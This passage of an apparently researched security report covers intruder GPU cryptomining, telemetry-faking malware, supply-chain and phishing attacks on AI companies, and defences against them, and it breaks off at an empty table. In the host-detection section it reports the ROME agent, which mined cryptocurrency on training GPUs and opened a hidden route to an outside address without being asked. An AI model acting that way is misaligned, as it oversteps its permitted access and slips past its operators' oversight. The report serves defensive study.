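At the median rent, an intruder mining on an H100 would cost the owner about $2.56 for every dollar the mining earns. An intruder who mined on eight H100s from 8 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday would earn $784, while the owner would pay $2,006 for GPUs it couldn't fully use. The owner would lose more if the mining also delayed a training run or slowed a service for customers.

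The income figures may be too high. Basu's eight-hour test cost $5.70 in rent but earned only 1.2477 coins, worth 95 cents at the June price. One possible reason is that the pool based its payments on recent work, which can disadvantage short-term miners. Income also fell quickly as more people joined, because each new miner raises H. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026) reported that an RTX 5090's estimated income had fallen from about $33.80 to $17.19 a day since April.

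Falling mining income drives out miners who rent their hardware, but not necessarily intruders, who pay nothing for it. At a coin price of $0.21, someone renting an RTX 3090 for 20 cents an hour would lose 72% of the rent. An intruder on the same card would still earn more than 5 cents an hour, and could do so on hundreds of cards at once. Operators shouldn't relax their monitoring when mining becomes unprofitable for honest miners.

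### Pearl's effect on GPU rents

Pearl may also have raised costs for operators whose systems had not been broken into. The main mining program became public on 15 May 2026. Basu reports that rents for cheaper GPUs on Vast.ai rose by an average of 38%, and that the share of those GPUs in use rose from 57% to 94%. Rents for data-centre GPUs such as the H100 rose by about 15% over the same period. Basu treats that 15% as the effect of general demand for AI and attributes the remaining 23 percentage points of the increase for cheaper GPUs to Pearl.

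This calculation assumes that without Pearl, both kinds of GPU would have risen by the same percentage. Basu supports the assumption with six months of stable prices beforehand. But data-centre GPUs were already unusually scarce. Half the providers SemiAnalysis asked for *The Great GPU Shortage* had no H100s or H200s left. Customers who couldn't get one may have turned to cheaper cards, which would have raised those rents even without Pearl. On the other hand, some people mined Pearl on H100s, and according to Philpot, the project's official pool accepted only H100s and H200s. Pearl could therefore have caused part of the 15% too, in which case Basu's method underestimates the effect.

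The timing is the stronger evidence. The median rent of an RTX 3090 had stayed near 15 cents an hour for half a year, then rose by 90% in the two weeks after the program's release. Pearl very likely caused some of that rise, but the figure of 23 points is less certain. Basu's estimate of $600,000 a year in extra rent covers about 2,000 machines on one marketplace and assumes the increase lasts all year. Rents there can also change sharply for other reasons. On 14 November, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* listed the typical rent of an RTX A4500 on Vast.ai at $0.408 an hour, 152% more than a week earlier.

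### SANSAR and its false GPU readings

Operators usually learn about GPU load from *telemetry*, the measurements a system reports about itself. *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an intruder who falsified these measurements. Elastic Security Labs, the research group of the software company Elastic, observed the attack in late October 2026, named the toolkit SANSAR, and described the attack in November.

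The intruder got in by submitting jobs to an exposed Ray cluster. One of the first jobs ran nvidia-smi, Nvidia's standard command for checking GPUs, and sent a list of the machine's GPUs to an outside server. Another job gave the intruder a remote command line. The intruder then added a login key for later access, gained full administrator rights and installed the toolkit.

Monitoring programs such as nvidia-smi get GPU readings by calling the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which gets them from the driver. SANSAR put its own code between the monitoring programs and this library. The altered library always reported a load of 0%. It replaced the temperature with a random value between 36 and 46 °C and the power with a random value between 100 and 200 watts. It also filtered the list of programs using the GPU.

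Deleting that library would not have removed everything, because SANSAR also installed a *rootkit*, software that hides an intruder from the operating system's own tools. The rootkit was a module loaded into the kernel, the core of the operating system, and it hid processes, folders and network connections. The intruder named it "acpi_thermal_mgr", which sounds like a normal part of temperature control, and added it to the files the machine loads each time it starts.

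The main SANSAR program received commands over the anonymity network Tor and could start or stop two miners, XMRig on the CPU and SRBMiner-MULTI on the GPU. It could also flood a chosen address with connection requests. A separate back door looked up its control server's address in a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and defenders can't simply have that program taken down.

An operator may be able to recognize the false readings, because real temperatures rise and fall gradually and tend to follow power, while random values jump about independently. Many GPUs draw less than 100 watts when idle, so a steady 0% load at 100 to 200 watts is odd. The operator can test the load reading by running a demanding job. If the reported load stays at 0%, it is false. A more careful intruder could avoid all these signs, for example by replaying readings recorded on a quiet day.

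### A monitor that outsiders could crash

An attacker can also interrupt telemetry without getting into the machine. Many operators collect readings with Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, which publishes each GPU's load, temperature, memory use and power at a web address for a central monitoring system to read. In October, Markovic (2026) reported in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* that researchers at Lava had found a flaw in this program. Nvidia had published a security bulletin about the flaw on 28 July, rating its severity 8.2 out of 10.

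The exporter could also publish debugging pages, some of which let a visitor hold a request open for a chosen time. Each open request used memory, so enough of them could exhaust it and crash the exporter. Lava's researchers at first blamed operators for exposing these pages, but then reproduced the problem with Nvidia's unmodified official version.

Four scans between March and May 2026 found more than 2,000 servers that published these readings to the internet without requiring a login. The servers reported more than 12,000 different GPUs, and about a quarter of the servers also exposed the debugging pages. The researchers did not report any attacks that used the flaw.

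An open exporter helps a would-be miner choose a target even if it never crashes, because its readings show the exact GPU model and how busy the GPU is. Operators should follow Nvidia's bulletin and keep the exporter on a private network. The monitoring system should also raise an alarm when readings stop arriving. If the system displays missing data as zero, a crashed exporter looks the same as an idle GPU.

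### Checks the intruder does not control

An intruder with full control of a machine can probably falsify anything the machine reports, but cannot as easily alter data from a power meter or network switch, or records stored elsewhere. Defenders therefore need to check each local reading against a source outside the machine.

| Reported by the machine | Independent check | Suspicious difference | Possible innocent explanation |
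|---|---|---|---|
| GPU load and power | Power meter in the rack | Much more power than the readings explain | Faulty sensor, CPU work, faster fans |
| Running programs | Job records stored elsewhere | GPU use without an approved job | Maintenance, or a test outside the usual system |
| Open connections | Traffic records from the switch or host | A connection the machine doesn't list | The connection closed before someone looked |
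| Driver and library files | Clean copies, compared on another system | A changed library or an unknown kernel module | A recent update |

Suppose a server has eight GPUs that each draw 600 watts, but the altered library reports an average of 150 watts each. The GPUs draw 4,800 watts in total and the library reports 1,200, which leaves 3,600 watts unexplained. If the rest of the server normally draws 1,500 watts, the meter shows 6,300 watts instead of the 2,700 expected from the library's readings. If the library reports random values between 100 and 200 watts per GPU, the gap stays between 3,200 and 4,000 watts.

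The operator first has to learn how closely its estimates match the meter on a normal day. If they are usually within 10%, or 270 watts for this server, the alarm could be set at 400 watts. It would then catch a single mining GPU, which leaves 450 watts unexplained. But if one meter serves four such servers, the normal error grows to more than 1,000 watts, and 450 watts is too little to stand out. Metering each server separately is therefore much better than metering the whole rack. The meter should report over its own network, so that an intruder on the server can't alter its readings.

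The electricity bill is a poor way to detect mining. Mining that draws an extra 3,600 watts uses 86.4 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs $8.64 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Few finance departments would notice that increase in a data centre's bill.

**Job records.** A power meter can't detect mining if the GPUs report their activity accurately, because the power drawn will match the reported activity. The operator then has to find out who is using the GPUs. It can compare the hours each GPU was busy with the jobs staff submitted, and investigate any use that no job accounts for. The list of approved jobs should come from a system outside the cluster, because an intruder who submits jobs through Ray looks like any other user in Ray's own records.

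An alert on any job from outside the approved system could have caught SANSAR early. The intruder's first jobs, which listed the GPUs and opened a remote command line, would have triggered it before the rootkit was in place to falsify the readings.

Alerts that cover only administrator accounts would miss some miners. *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a mining group that gave up administrator access and impersonated ordinary users to avoid attention. The records therefore have to show whether any particular user, administrator or not, had a job running at a given time.

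**Network flows.** A rootkit can hide a connection from tools on the machine, but the packets still pass through the switch. Most cloud hosts can also record which addresses a machine exchanged data with, how much, and for how long. The operator should look for long-lasting connections, even those that carry little data, to destinations the machine has no reason to contact. For example, a GPU server rarely needs to use Tor or read from the Ethereum blockchain.

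Port numbers and lists of known pools are as unreliable for detecting mining as they are for egress control. A miner can reach its pool through an unlisted relay, and SANSAR included a legitimate tool that disguises Tor traffic. Comparing destinations with those the machine normally uses avoids part of this problem, but produces many false alarms on research machines that download from new places every day.

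**Driver integrity.** *Unmasking the unseen* (Groenewoud and Sprooten, 2025) divides Linux rootkits into kernel modules, altered shared libraries and newer ones based on eBPF, a way of running small programs inside the kernel. SANSAR combined a kernel module with an altered library. The operator can look for such changes by comparing the NVML library with Nvidia's original file, checking the loaded kernel modules against an approved list, and examining the start-up files.

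A compromised machine can also return false answers to these questions. The dependable way to check it is to start it from a trusted external disk or examine a copy of its disk on another computer. This interrupts the owner's work, so it makes sense to do it after another check has found a difference, and occasionally on machines chosen at random.

Operators can also require a valid signature on every kernel module, which makes it harder to load a rootkit. SANSAR's module was compiled on the victim's machine with a standard Linux tool. Nvidia's drivers are often compiled with the same tool, so operators can't always remove it, but they can compile drivers on a separate machine and distribute signed copies.

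An operator that rents its GPUs usually can't see the power meter, but it can run the same short test job at irregular times and measure how long it takes. A miner that uses nearly all of a GPU will slow the job noticeably. The test can't identify the cause, since another customer's work or an overheating GPU could also slow the job, and an intruder who notices the test can pause the miner. It is still useful because it works even if the machine misreports its load, though the timing should come from a clock on another computer.

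A difference in one of these checks justifies looking at the others, and two differences at the same time justify isolating the machine. If an intruder has installed a rootkit, the operator will have to rebuild the machine rather than just delete the miner.

### Detection by the host

Hosts have evidence that their customers lack, because they run the network, can meter power in their own data centres, and can sometimes examine a virtual machine from outside. For example, Amazon's GuardDuty checks a customer's traffic and DNS lookups against addresses known to be involved in mining. Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection scans the memory of virtual machines for mining software without installing anything inside them.

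An intruder inside the machine can't easily switch such services off, but both methods have gaps. Lists of addresses miss new pools, relays and Tor. A memory scan can find a familiar miner even after the intruder renames it, but may miss a rewritten one. The scan also requires the host to read the memory, which it usually can't do when a customer rents a whole physical server or encrypts the memory.

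False alarms are a particular problem because mining is rare. Suppose a host monitors 10,000 servers, of which 10 are mining. A rule that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones. If the host raises an alarm only when a second, independent check of the same accuracy also flags the server, it gets about eight correct alarms and one false one. The improvement would be smaller in practice because the same legitimate program can trigger both checks. For example, a scientific simulation, like a miner, may keep a GPU at full load for days while using little memory and almost no network bandwidth.

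Some of the mining a host detects may be intentional, since customers have rented GPUs to mine Pearl. A company that builds cryptocurrency software may contact the same addresses as a miner. Pearl could also make it harder to tell theft from normal business. Together AI, which rents out models and GPUs, sells access to a model at a discount that it funds with Pearl coins. Philpot writes that Together AI gets the coins from the same calculations that answer its customers, but Basu says that the company's inference is separate from the mining network. If Philpot is right, traffic to the Pearl network can come from an AI server that is serving customers as intended.

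Operators should tell the host in advance whether they permit any mining, and ask what it will do after an alarm. An emailed alert can go unread all weekend, but an automatic shutdown after a false alarm could end a training run that had been going for weeks. A reasonable compromise is to block the suspicious connection first, which stops a miner's income but leaves most legitimate work running.

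In at least one case, a cloud host's firewall caught mining that was not the work of an intruder. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall alerted ROME's developers to a burst of security violations from their training servers, including traffic that looked like mining. They first suspected a faulty network setting or a break-in. But the violations recurred in separate training runs, so they compared the times of the alerts with their records of the agent's actions. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME called tools and ran code.

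According to the developers, the agent used GPUs assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case opened a hidden route from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Nobody had asked it to do either, and its tasks didn't require them. The match between the two sets of records is good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic. The evidence of mining is weaker, because the paper doesn't report which coin or mining program was involved, how long the mining lasted or whether it earned anything.

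The firewall alerts showed only that something on the servers was behaving like a miner. The developers found the cause because they had kept timestamped records of every tool the agent used. Operators that let agents run code on GPU servers need the same records, stored where the agent can't change them. They should also apply the limits on outgoing connections to the agent's test environment, because a job that staff have approved can start mining too.

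## Protecting staff, suppliers and software maintainers from deception

The defences described so far depend on people who approve jobs, hold keys and install updates. An attacker who deceives one of them can use that person's permissions instead of breaking through a technical barrier. The target may work for the operator or a supplier, or may be a volunteer who maintains a software package the service installs.

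Attackers can email an employee a malicious attachment. They can phone the support desk and pretend to be an employee who has lost a phone, or phone an employee and pretend to be the support desk. They can send invitations to a fake company workspace, apply for jobs under false identities, or spend weeks befriending a package maintainer.

In other incidents, the attacker stole a credential and is not reported to have deceived anyone. Theft and deception need different defences, because being careful with emails does not protect a key that someone left in a public file.

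| Case | Target | Deception or credential theft |
|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter emails, 2024 | OpenAI's staff | Attempted deception |
| Emails about a faulty AI tool, May 2024 | People tied to one US AI organisation | Attempted deception |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | A supplier of OpenAI | Successful deception by text message |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | The maker of an AI gateway | Credential theft; no deception reported |
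| Axios package, March 2026 | The maintainer of a library that OpenAI used | Successful deception |
| False OpenAI organisation, June 2026 | A company that received invitations through OpenAI's platform | Attempted deception |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | The maker of an AI gateway | Leaked key and stolen tokens; no deception reported |

### Emails to staff at AI companies

In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had tried to infect its employees' computers earlier that year. The group posed as a ChatGPT user and sent emails asking for customer support, with malicious attachments, as Fiegerman (2024) reported in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*. The malware would have let the group take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI said its security controls blocked the emails before they reached the employees' work accounts.

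The email-security company Proofpoint had described a similar attempt in May 2024. According to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*, a Chinese-speaking group emailed fewer than ten people tied to one leading US AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. The sender claimed to have trouble with an AI tool and said the details were in an attached zip file, which contained malware. The two reports may describe the same campaign, but neither establishes that.

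Both groups chose a pretext that is hard to refuse, since support staff have to read complaints from strangers and often need to open files from them. The operator can have staff open customers' files on an isolated machine that holds no passwords and can't reach internal systems. A rule against opening unexpected attachments would stop staff from doing their jobs.

### A text message to a supplier

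Mixpanel, an analytics company, measured how developers used OpenAI's API website. In November 2025, an attacker used a deceptive text message to get into some of Mixpanel's internal systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) reports that Mixpanel confirmed the text-message attack.

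According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the attacker who broke into Mixpanel exported the names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers of some API users and a limited number of ChatGPT users. The data included no passwords, API keys, prompts or payment details, and the attacker did not enter OpenAI's systems. Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 8 or 9 November (accounts differ) but did not give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November. The attacker therefore had more than two weeks to use the data before OpenAI could tell customers what it contained.

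Attackers can use names, addresses and account identifiers to write convincing messages, and OpenAI warned the affected users to expect such messages. It also stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its suppliers and raised its requirements for them.

An operator can reduce this risk by sending suppliers less data. An analytics service, for example, can usually tell users apart by a random identifier instead of a name and email address. The contract should also set a deadline for the supplier to report a breach and hand over the affected records.

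### Invitations from a genuine address

In June 2026, several employees of Push Security, a browser-security company, received emails inviting them to join an OpenAI organisation called "Push Security Inc". *We coined the poisoned tenant attack in 2023* (Jennings, 2026) describes how an outsider had created the organisation and used the name of Push's chief executive. OpenAI's own system sent the emails, so they passed every check for forged senders. The emails included a one-line warning that the inviter's email domain did not match the recipient's.

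Jennings, who works at Push, accepted an invitation so that he could investigate. He joined with a single click, even though he was not logged in to ChatGPT in that browser. The outsider had given everyone invited full administrative rights and attached a payment card, which Jennings thinks was stolen. No other employee had joined, and Push lost no data.

The attacker's aim is uncertain. Jennings suggests that the attacker wanted employees to use the organisation for work, which could have exposed source code and other confidential material in their prompts. The working payment card supports this theory, because a request for payment would have led staff to check with colleagues about who had set up the account. The targets were companies that might use OpenAI's services, and OpenAI was not breached.

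Scammers had already used the feature more crudely. In January, Kaspersky (2026) described people who put links and fraudulent phone numbers in the organisation name field, so that OpenAI's emails delivered them.

Companies can protect staff by listing the official workspace for each service and having them check any other invitation with a colleague. AI operators that offer shared workspaces could require account holders to prove they control a company's domain before using the company's name, or let companies block their staff from joining outside organisations.

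### Lures that only borrow an AI brand

Many attackers use the name of an AI product without attacking the company behind it. Microsoft describes several such campaigns from spring 2026 and believes none involved a break-in at the companies they named. One sent as many as 100,000 emails in a day, mainly to collect payment-card details from people who thought they were renewing ChatGPT Plus. Counting these emails as attacks on OpenAI would greatly exaggerate how often attackers target AI infrastructure.

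Operators' staff can be tricked into installing malware. In April, attackers published a fake DeepSeek V4 installer on GitHub within hours of the model's announcement. It installed a program that steals passwords and other information. Four days after the announcement, a Bing search for the model's weights listed the fake page above DeepSeek's official one. An engineer looking for a new model to test could easily have downloaded the installer. Keeping approved copies on an internal server, which makes egress control workable, would also help prevent this mistake.

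Another campaign that month sent false notices about violations of Claude's rules to people at more than 2,000 organisations. The last page was offline when Microsoft examined it, but the surrounding code suggested that it had imitated Microsoft's login page and intercepted login sessions. A passkey would have protected against that kind of page.

### Two weeks to deceive one maintainer

Axios, a JavaScript library that many programs use to send web requests, receives nearly 100 million downloads a week. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces lead maintainer Jason Saayman's account of how attackers reached him.

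About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as a company's founder contacted Saayman and invited him to a Slack workspace. The workspace had the company's branding, channels with plausible posts, and profiles of supposed colleagues. The attackers then arranged a Microsoft Teams meeting that several people seemed to attend. When a message said that something on Saayman's computer was out of date, he installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers remote control of it. They took his login for npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, and published two malicious versions of Axios on 31 March 2026.

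The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers belonged to a North Korean group, and that other maintainers had received similar approaches. One, Pelle Wessman, joined a fake podcast recording and refused to install an app that would supposedly fix an error. The attackers then asked him to run a command, and deleted the conversation when he refused that too. Jean Burellier declined a fake Teams update and suggested another time, and the attackers removed him from their workspace. Both went along with the meeting until the attackers wanted them to run software. That is a good point to apply a firm rule against installing anything during a call at the request of another participant or a message on the meeting page.

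The deception reached OpenAI through an automated job that it used to sign its Mac apps. The job downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), and had access to the certificate that shows users an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI concluded from the order of the job's steps that the malware probably had not copied the certificate, but replaced the certificate anyway. The company found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or altered its software.

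### LiteLLM: credential theft, twice

The March compromise of LiteLLM began in Trivy, a security scanner. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces it to attackers who abused one of Trivy's automated workflows on GitHub. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), LiteLLM's build system then downloaded the altered scanner, which searched the build machine's memory and found the token for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers used this token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

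These versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets from the computers where people installed them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) says PyPI blocked them about three hours after the first upload. Operators checking their records should use the longer period. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports researchers' later estimate that more than 2,500 organisations may have exposed credentials.

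The October compromise began with a mistake by LiteLLM's staff. On 27 May, someone published a settings file containing the master key for an internal tool that ran AI agents. The team removed the file but never revoked the key, as Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 10 October, an intruder used the key to enter the tool.

The tool held a GitHub access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so the intruder gained control of all its code. They added automated jobs that copied secrets from the build system and obtained two more engineers' tokens. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) independently dates these jobs to 11 days before the malicious release. The intruder then redirected the release process to their own code and published version 1.107.0 on 21 October.

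The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the compromised LiteLLM package, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). One organisation can download a package many times, so this isn't a count of victims. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen AWS credentials, the usual first step in LLMjacking.

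Anti-phishing training would not have prevented either compromise. Denying the scanner access to the publishing token on the build machine could have prevented the March theft. Revoking the leaked key in May would have closed the route the October intruder used.

### Why a passkey fails on a false site

Many services protect accounts with a password and a six-digit code from a phone. An attacker can defeat both by putting a false website between the victim and the real one:

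1. The victim follows a link to the false site and types the password. The false site passes it to the real site.
2. The real site requests a code, and the false site shows the same request.
3. The victim types the code, and the false site passes it on before it expires, usually within 30 seconds.
4. The real site accepts both and returns a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps a browser logged in. The attacker keeps the cookie.

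The code fails because it is equally valid wherever the victim types it. A passkey is tied to one website. When a user registers, their device creates a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which it sends to the site. The device also records the site's domain. A later login works like this:

1. The site sends a challenge, a random value for one login only. A false site can get a challenge from the real site and pass it on.
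2. The browser gives the challenge to the device, along with the address of the page that is actually open. The page can't change that address.
3. The device looks for a passkey for that domain. On a false site it finds none, so the login stops.

Even if a faulty device signed the challenge, the real site would reject the result, because the signature covers the page's address. In simplified form, the device calculates

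s = Sign(k, A ‖ H(C))

where k is the private key, H a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. A contains a hash of the site's domain, and C contains the challenge and the page's address. The site checks s with the public key and confirms that both addresses are its own.

The user doesn't have to notice a misspelt address and never types anything an attacker could use on the real site. A physical security key can work the same way, with the private key stored on a separate device.

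### Stolen sessions and weaker ways in

Many services let users sign in with a password and code instead of a passkey. An attacker can then use a fake site to tell users that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the code. The operator should turn off weaker sign-in methods for administrators and anyone who can publish software, and give them a second passkey in case they lose the first.

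A passkey also protects only the login. Malware on the user's computer can copy the session cookie afterwards, as could have happened to any maintainer who installed the false Teams update. Feross Aboukhadijeh, chief executive of the security company Socket, told The Hacker News that two-factor login "doesn't matter" at that point. He is right about an existing session, but the operator can still limit what that session allows by keeping sessions short and requiring a new passkey check before someone creates a key or publishes a release. These measures make the attack harder, although an intruder with remote control of the computer may wait for the user to pass the check.

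Tokens that programs use can bypass two-factor authentication. The GitHub token in the October LiteLLM attack came from a login that had already passed this check, and Wang notes that GitHub doesn't require it again when someone uses such a token for sensitive changes. An automated tool should have its own account and a token limited to the repositories it needs.

Passkeys don't help when the harmful action needs no login, such as joining Push's false organisation, or when the real user approves it. An employee can log in securely and then give a malicious app permission to read company files.

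### Account recovery and call-back checks

People lose phones and security keys, so every service needs a way to restore access. If the support desk resets an account for anyone who knows the employee's name, manager and birthday, an attacker can skip the passkey. The desk should treat a reset as seriously as issuing a new key.

In a *call-back check*, the support worker ends the call and phones the employee on a number already in the staff directory. The worker must not use a number the caller provides or trust the number on the display, which a caller can forge. A cloned voice doesn't help the attacker, because the return call goes to the real employee. The check fails if the attacker has already taken over the employee's phone number or changed the directory. A recent change to a phone number should therefore block a reset until someone confirms the change another way.

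A lost phone is the most common legitimate reason for a reset, so there may be no number to call. Instead, the employee's manager can confirm their identity on a video call, or the employee can visit an office with an identity document. Before a reset for an administrator, the operator can require approval from both the manager and a second support worker, notify all the administrator's other devices, and wait several hours so that the real administrator has time to object. The delay also keeps an administrator with a legitimate request locked out, which is another reason to issue spare passkeys.

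Employees can use the same check when someone claims to be the support desk, by hanging up and calling the desk's published number. Saayman could have contacted the supposed founder's company through its public website, although the real company might have taken days to reply. The operator should also publish what its staff will never request. OpenAI, for example, tells customers that it doesn't ask for passwords, API keys or verification codes by email, text or chat.

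### Two people or two tokens

Under two-person approval, nobody can publish a release or use especially sensitive access alone. LiteLLM normally required one engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve it. In the week of the October attack, the company relaxed this rule to allow more frequent releases, letting any two engineers start and approve one. The intruder, who worked for neither LiteLLM nor its customers, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The release system recorded two engineers, although one person had taken both steps.

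Restoring the office device might not have stopped the attack. Wang points out that the intruder also had the owner's token and could have used it to relax the rule. But that would have left conspicuous records, which Wang thinks the intruder wanted to avoid. The intruder had already failed to get approval for a change to the protected release code, and had used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions on that code.

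A rule requiring two people to approve each release has to depend on people more than on accounts. Each approver should confirm with a physical key, and no single person, including the owner, should be able to change the rule. Any attempt to change it should alert people who can't approve releases. The second approver also needs to compare the release with the reviewed code, since approving every request without checking only delays a release by a few seconds.

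Requiring approval inside the release process wouldn't have stopped the March attack, because the attackers uploaded directly to PyPI. To block such uploads, the publisher has to configure the package index to accept releases only from the approved process. Saayman moved Axios towards this after his account was misused, by replacing a stored login with short-lived publishing credentials. Aboukhadijeh doubts that this helps once malware controls a maintainer's computer, since the malware can presumably start the approved process too. Requiring a second person's approval addresses that objection, unless the attacker deceives both people.

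The same rule suits other rare and dangerous actions, such as granting administrator rights, exporting many secrets or copying a model's weights, but it would be too slow for everyday work. One person should be able to stop something alone. LiteLLM froze the malicious PyPI release about 23 minutes after noticing it, but took almost an hour longer to remove the Docker images because it first had to wake the people with access.

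### Waiting before installing a new package

Operators can't control how maintainers protect their accounts, but they can decide when their own systems install a new version. OpenAI attributed the Axios incident to two settings in its signing job. The job identified an outside component by a *floating tag*, a label that can later be moved to different code, rather than by the fingerprint of one exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages, so it could install a version published minutes earlier.

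A 24-hour minimum age for new package versions would have been long enough to avoid the malicious releases in all three package attacks. npm removed the first malicious Axios version after just under three hours. The March LiteLLM versions were available for at most three hours, according to Snyk, and the October version stayed on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes. A 24-hour wait still allows an operator to install most fixes within three days. If attackers are already using a flaw, someone can review the new version and approve an exception. The usual setting applies only to packages, but the wait has to cover container images too, because the October attacker also published malicious Docker images.

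OpenAI's next incident happened before it had finished introducing a minimum package age, checks on where packages came from, and stronger protection for secrets in its build systems. In May 2026, malware in TanStack, another JavaScript library, infected two employees' devices and stole a limited set of credentials from internal code stores, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The two devices did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. OpenAI isolated the devices, ended the users' sessions, replaced the credentials and restricted software releases while it investigated. It reported no misuse of the stolen credentials and did not describe any deception of its staff.

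Signatures offer limited protection against malicious releases. LiteLLM began signing its Docker images after March so that users could verify their source. But the malicious October release went through LiteLLM's own release process, so a valid signature would only have confirmed its source.

### Applicants who are not who they claim to be

A fraudulent job applicant wants the operator to give them an account, a laptop and a passkey. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists deceptive employment schemes among the misuse it investigated. None of the incidents described above began with a fraudulent applicant, so the reason to check applicants is the harm one could do once hired.

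The employer can compare the applicant's face with an identity document in a live interview, and call former employers on numbers it finds itself. It should confirm that the person who starts work is the one it interviewed, ideally by handing over the laptop in person. If the new hire changes the laptop's delivery address at the last minute, the employer should ask why. Applying the same checks to every candidate for similar access avoids singling people out by nationality or accent.

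These checks can miss a real person who works for someone else. New employees should therefore start with access only to what they need for their first tasks, and two-person approval should apply to them as it does to everyone else.

### What phishing training achieves

Companies commonly send employees simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this at UC San Diego Health, a large medical organisation. They randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups of about 3,950 and sent each employee one simulated email a month for eight months of 2023. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups saw either a static page or an interactive exercise, with advice that was either general or specific to the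 email they had clicked on.

Averaged across the ten emails, the groups with training clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, which clicked about 13.8% of the time. Training therefore prevented roughly one click in eight, but the content of the email affected the click rate far more.

| Subject of the simulated email | Control group | Four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
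| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Suppose an attacker emails a team of 20, and each member has an independent 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If training reduces each person's chance to 8.3%, the team's chance is still 82%, so the training does little to stop an attacker who needs only one employee to click.

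The effect is small partly because only people who click receive the training, and they mostly ignore it. More than half the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than 24% of all sessions. Those who completed interactive exercises were 19% less likely to click later, but they may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between clicking and how recently employees had taken their compulsory annual course.

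Earlier results were worse. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training did not make people more resistant to phishing and could even make them more susceptible. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a slight improvement, but according to Ho and colleagues, a simple warning about the consequences of failing worked as well as the training. Reminding people that phishing exists may therefore matter more than what the training teaches.

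These experiments tested links in emails, so they provide little evidence about attacks that use weeks of friendly conversation followed by a video call. Engineers at an AI company may also respond differently from hospital staff. Still, the evidence is strong enough that an operator shouldn't treat training as a substitute for passkeys or approval rules.

Employees were more useful as a source of warnings. Lain and colleagues found that staff reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, that the extra work was manageable, and that people kept reporting over long periods. If 20 people receive a phishing email and 10% click, a report from any of the other 18 lets the security team remove the email from the remaining inboxes. Operators should make reporting as easy as pressing a button and avoid punishing people who click, because employees who fear punishment may hide a click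 that the security team needs to know about.

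## Diagnosing and responding to an attack

When an AI service slows down or its bill jumps, the team on duty often can't tell at first whether someone is attacking it. A failed data centre, a faulty update and a traffic flood can look the same to users. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current guidance of NIST, the US standards institute. It distinguishes an *adverse event*, which is anything with a harmful effect, whatever its cause, from a *cybersecurity incident*, in which someone endangers a system without authority or breaks its security rules. It recommends writing down in advance when an adverse event counts as an incident, so the team doesn't have to argue about it during an outage.

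### Three outages in one morning

On 3 September 2026, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT began to fail within 80 minutes of each other. Walker noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) that single outages are common but three at once are unusual. The table combines times and causes from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

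| Service | Began (UTC) | Ended (UTC) | Company's stated cause | Not explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
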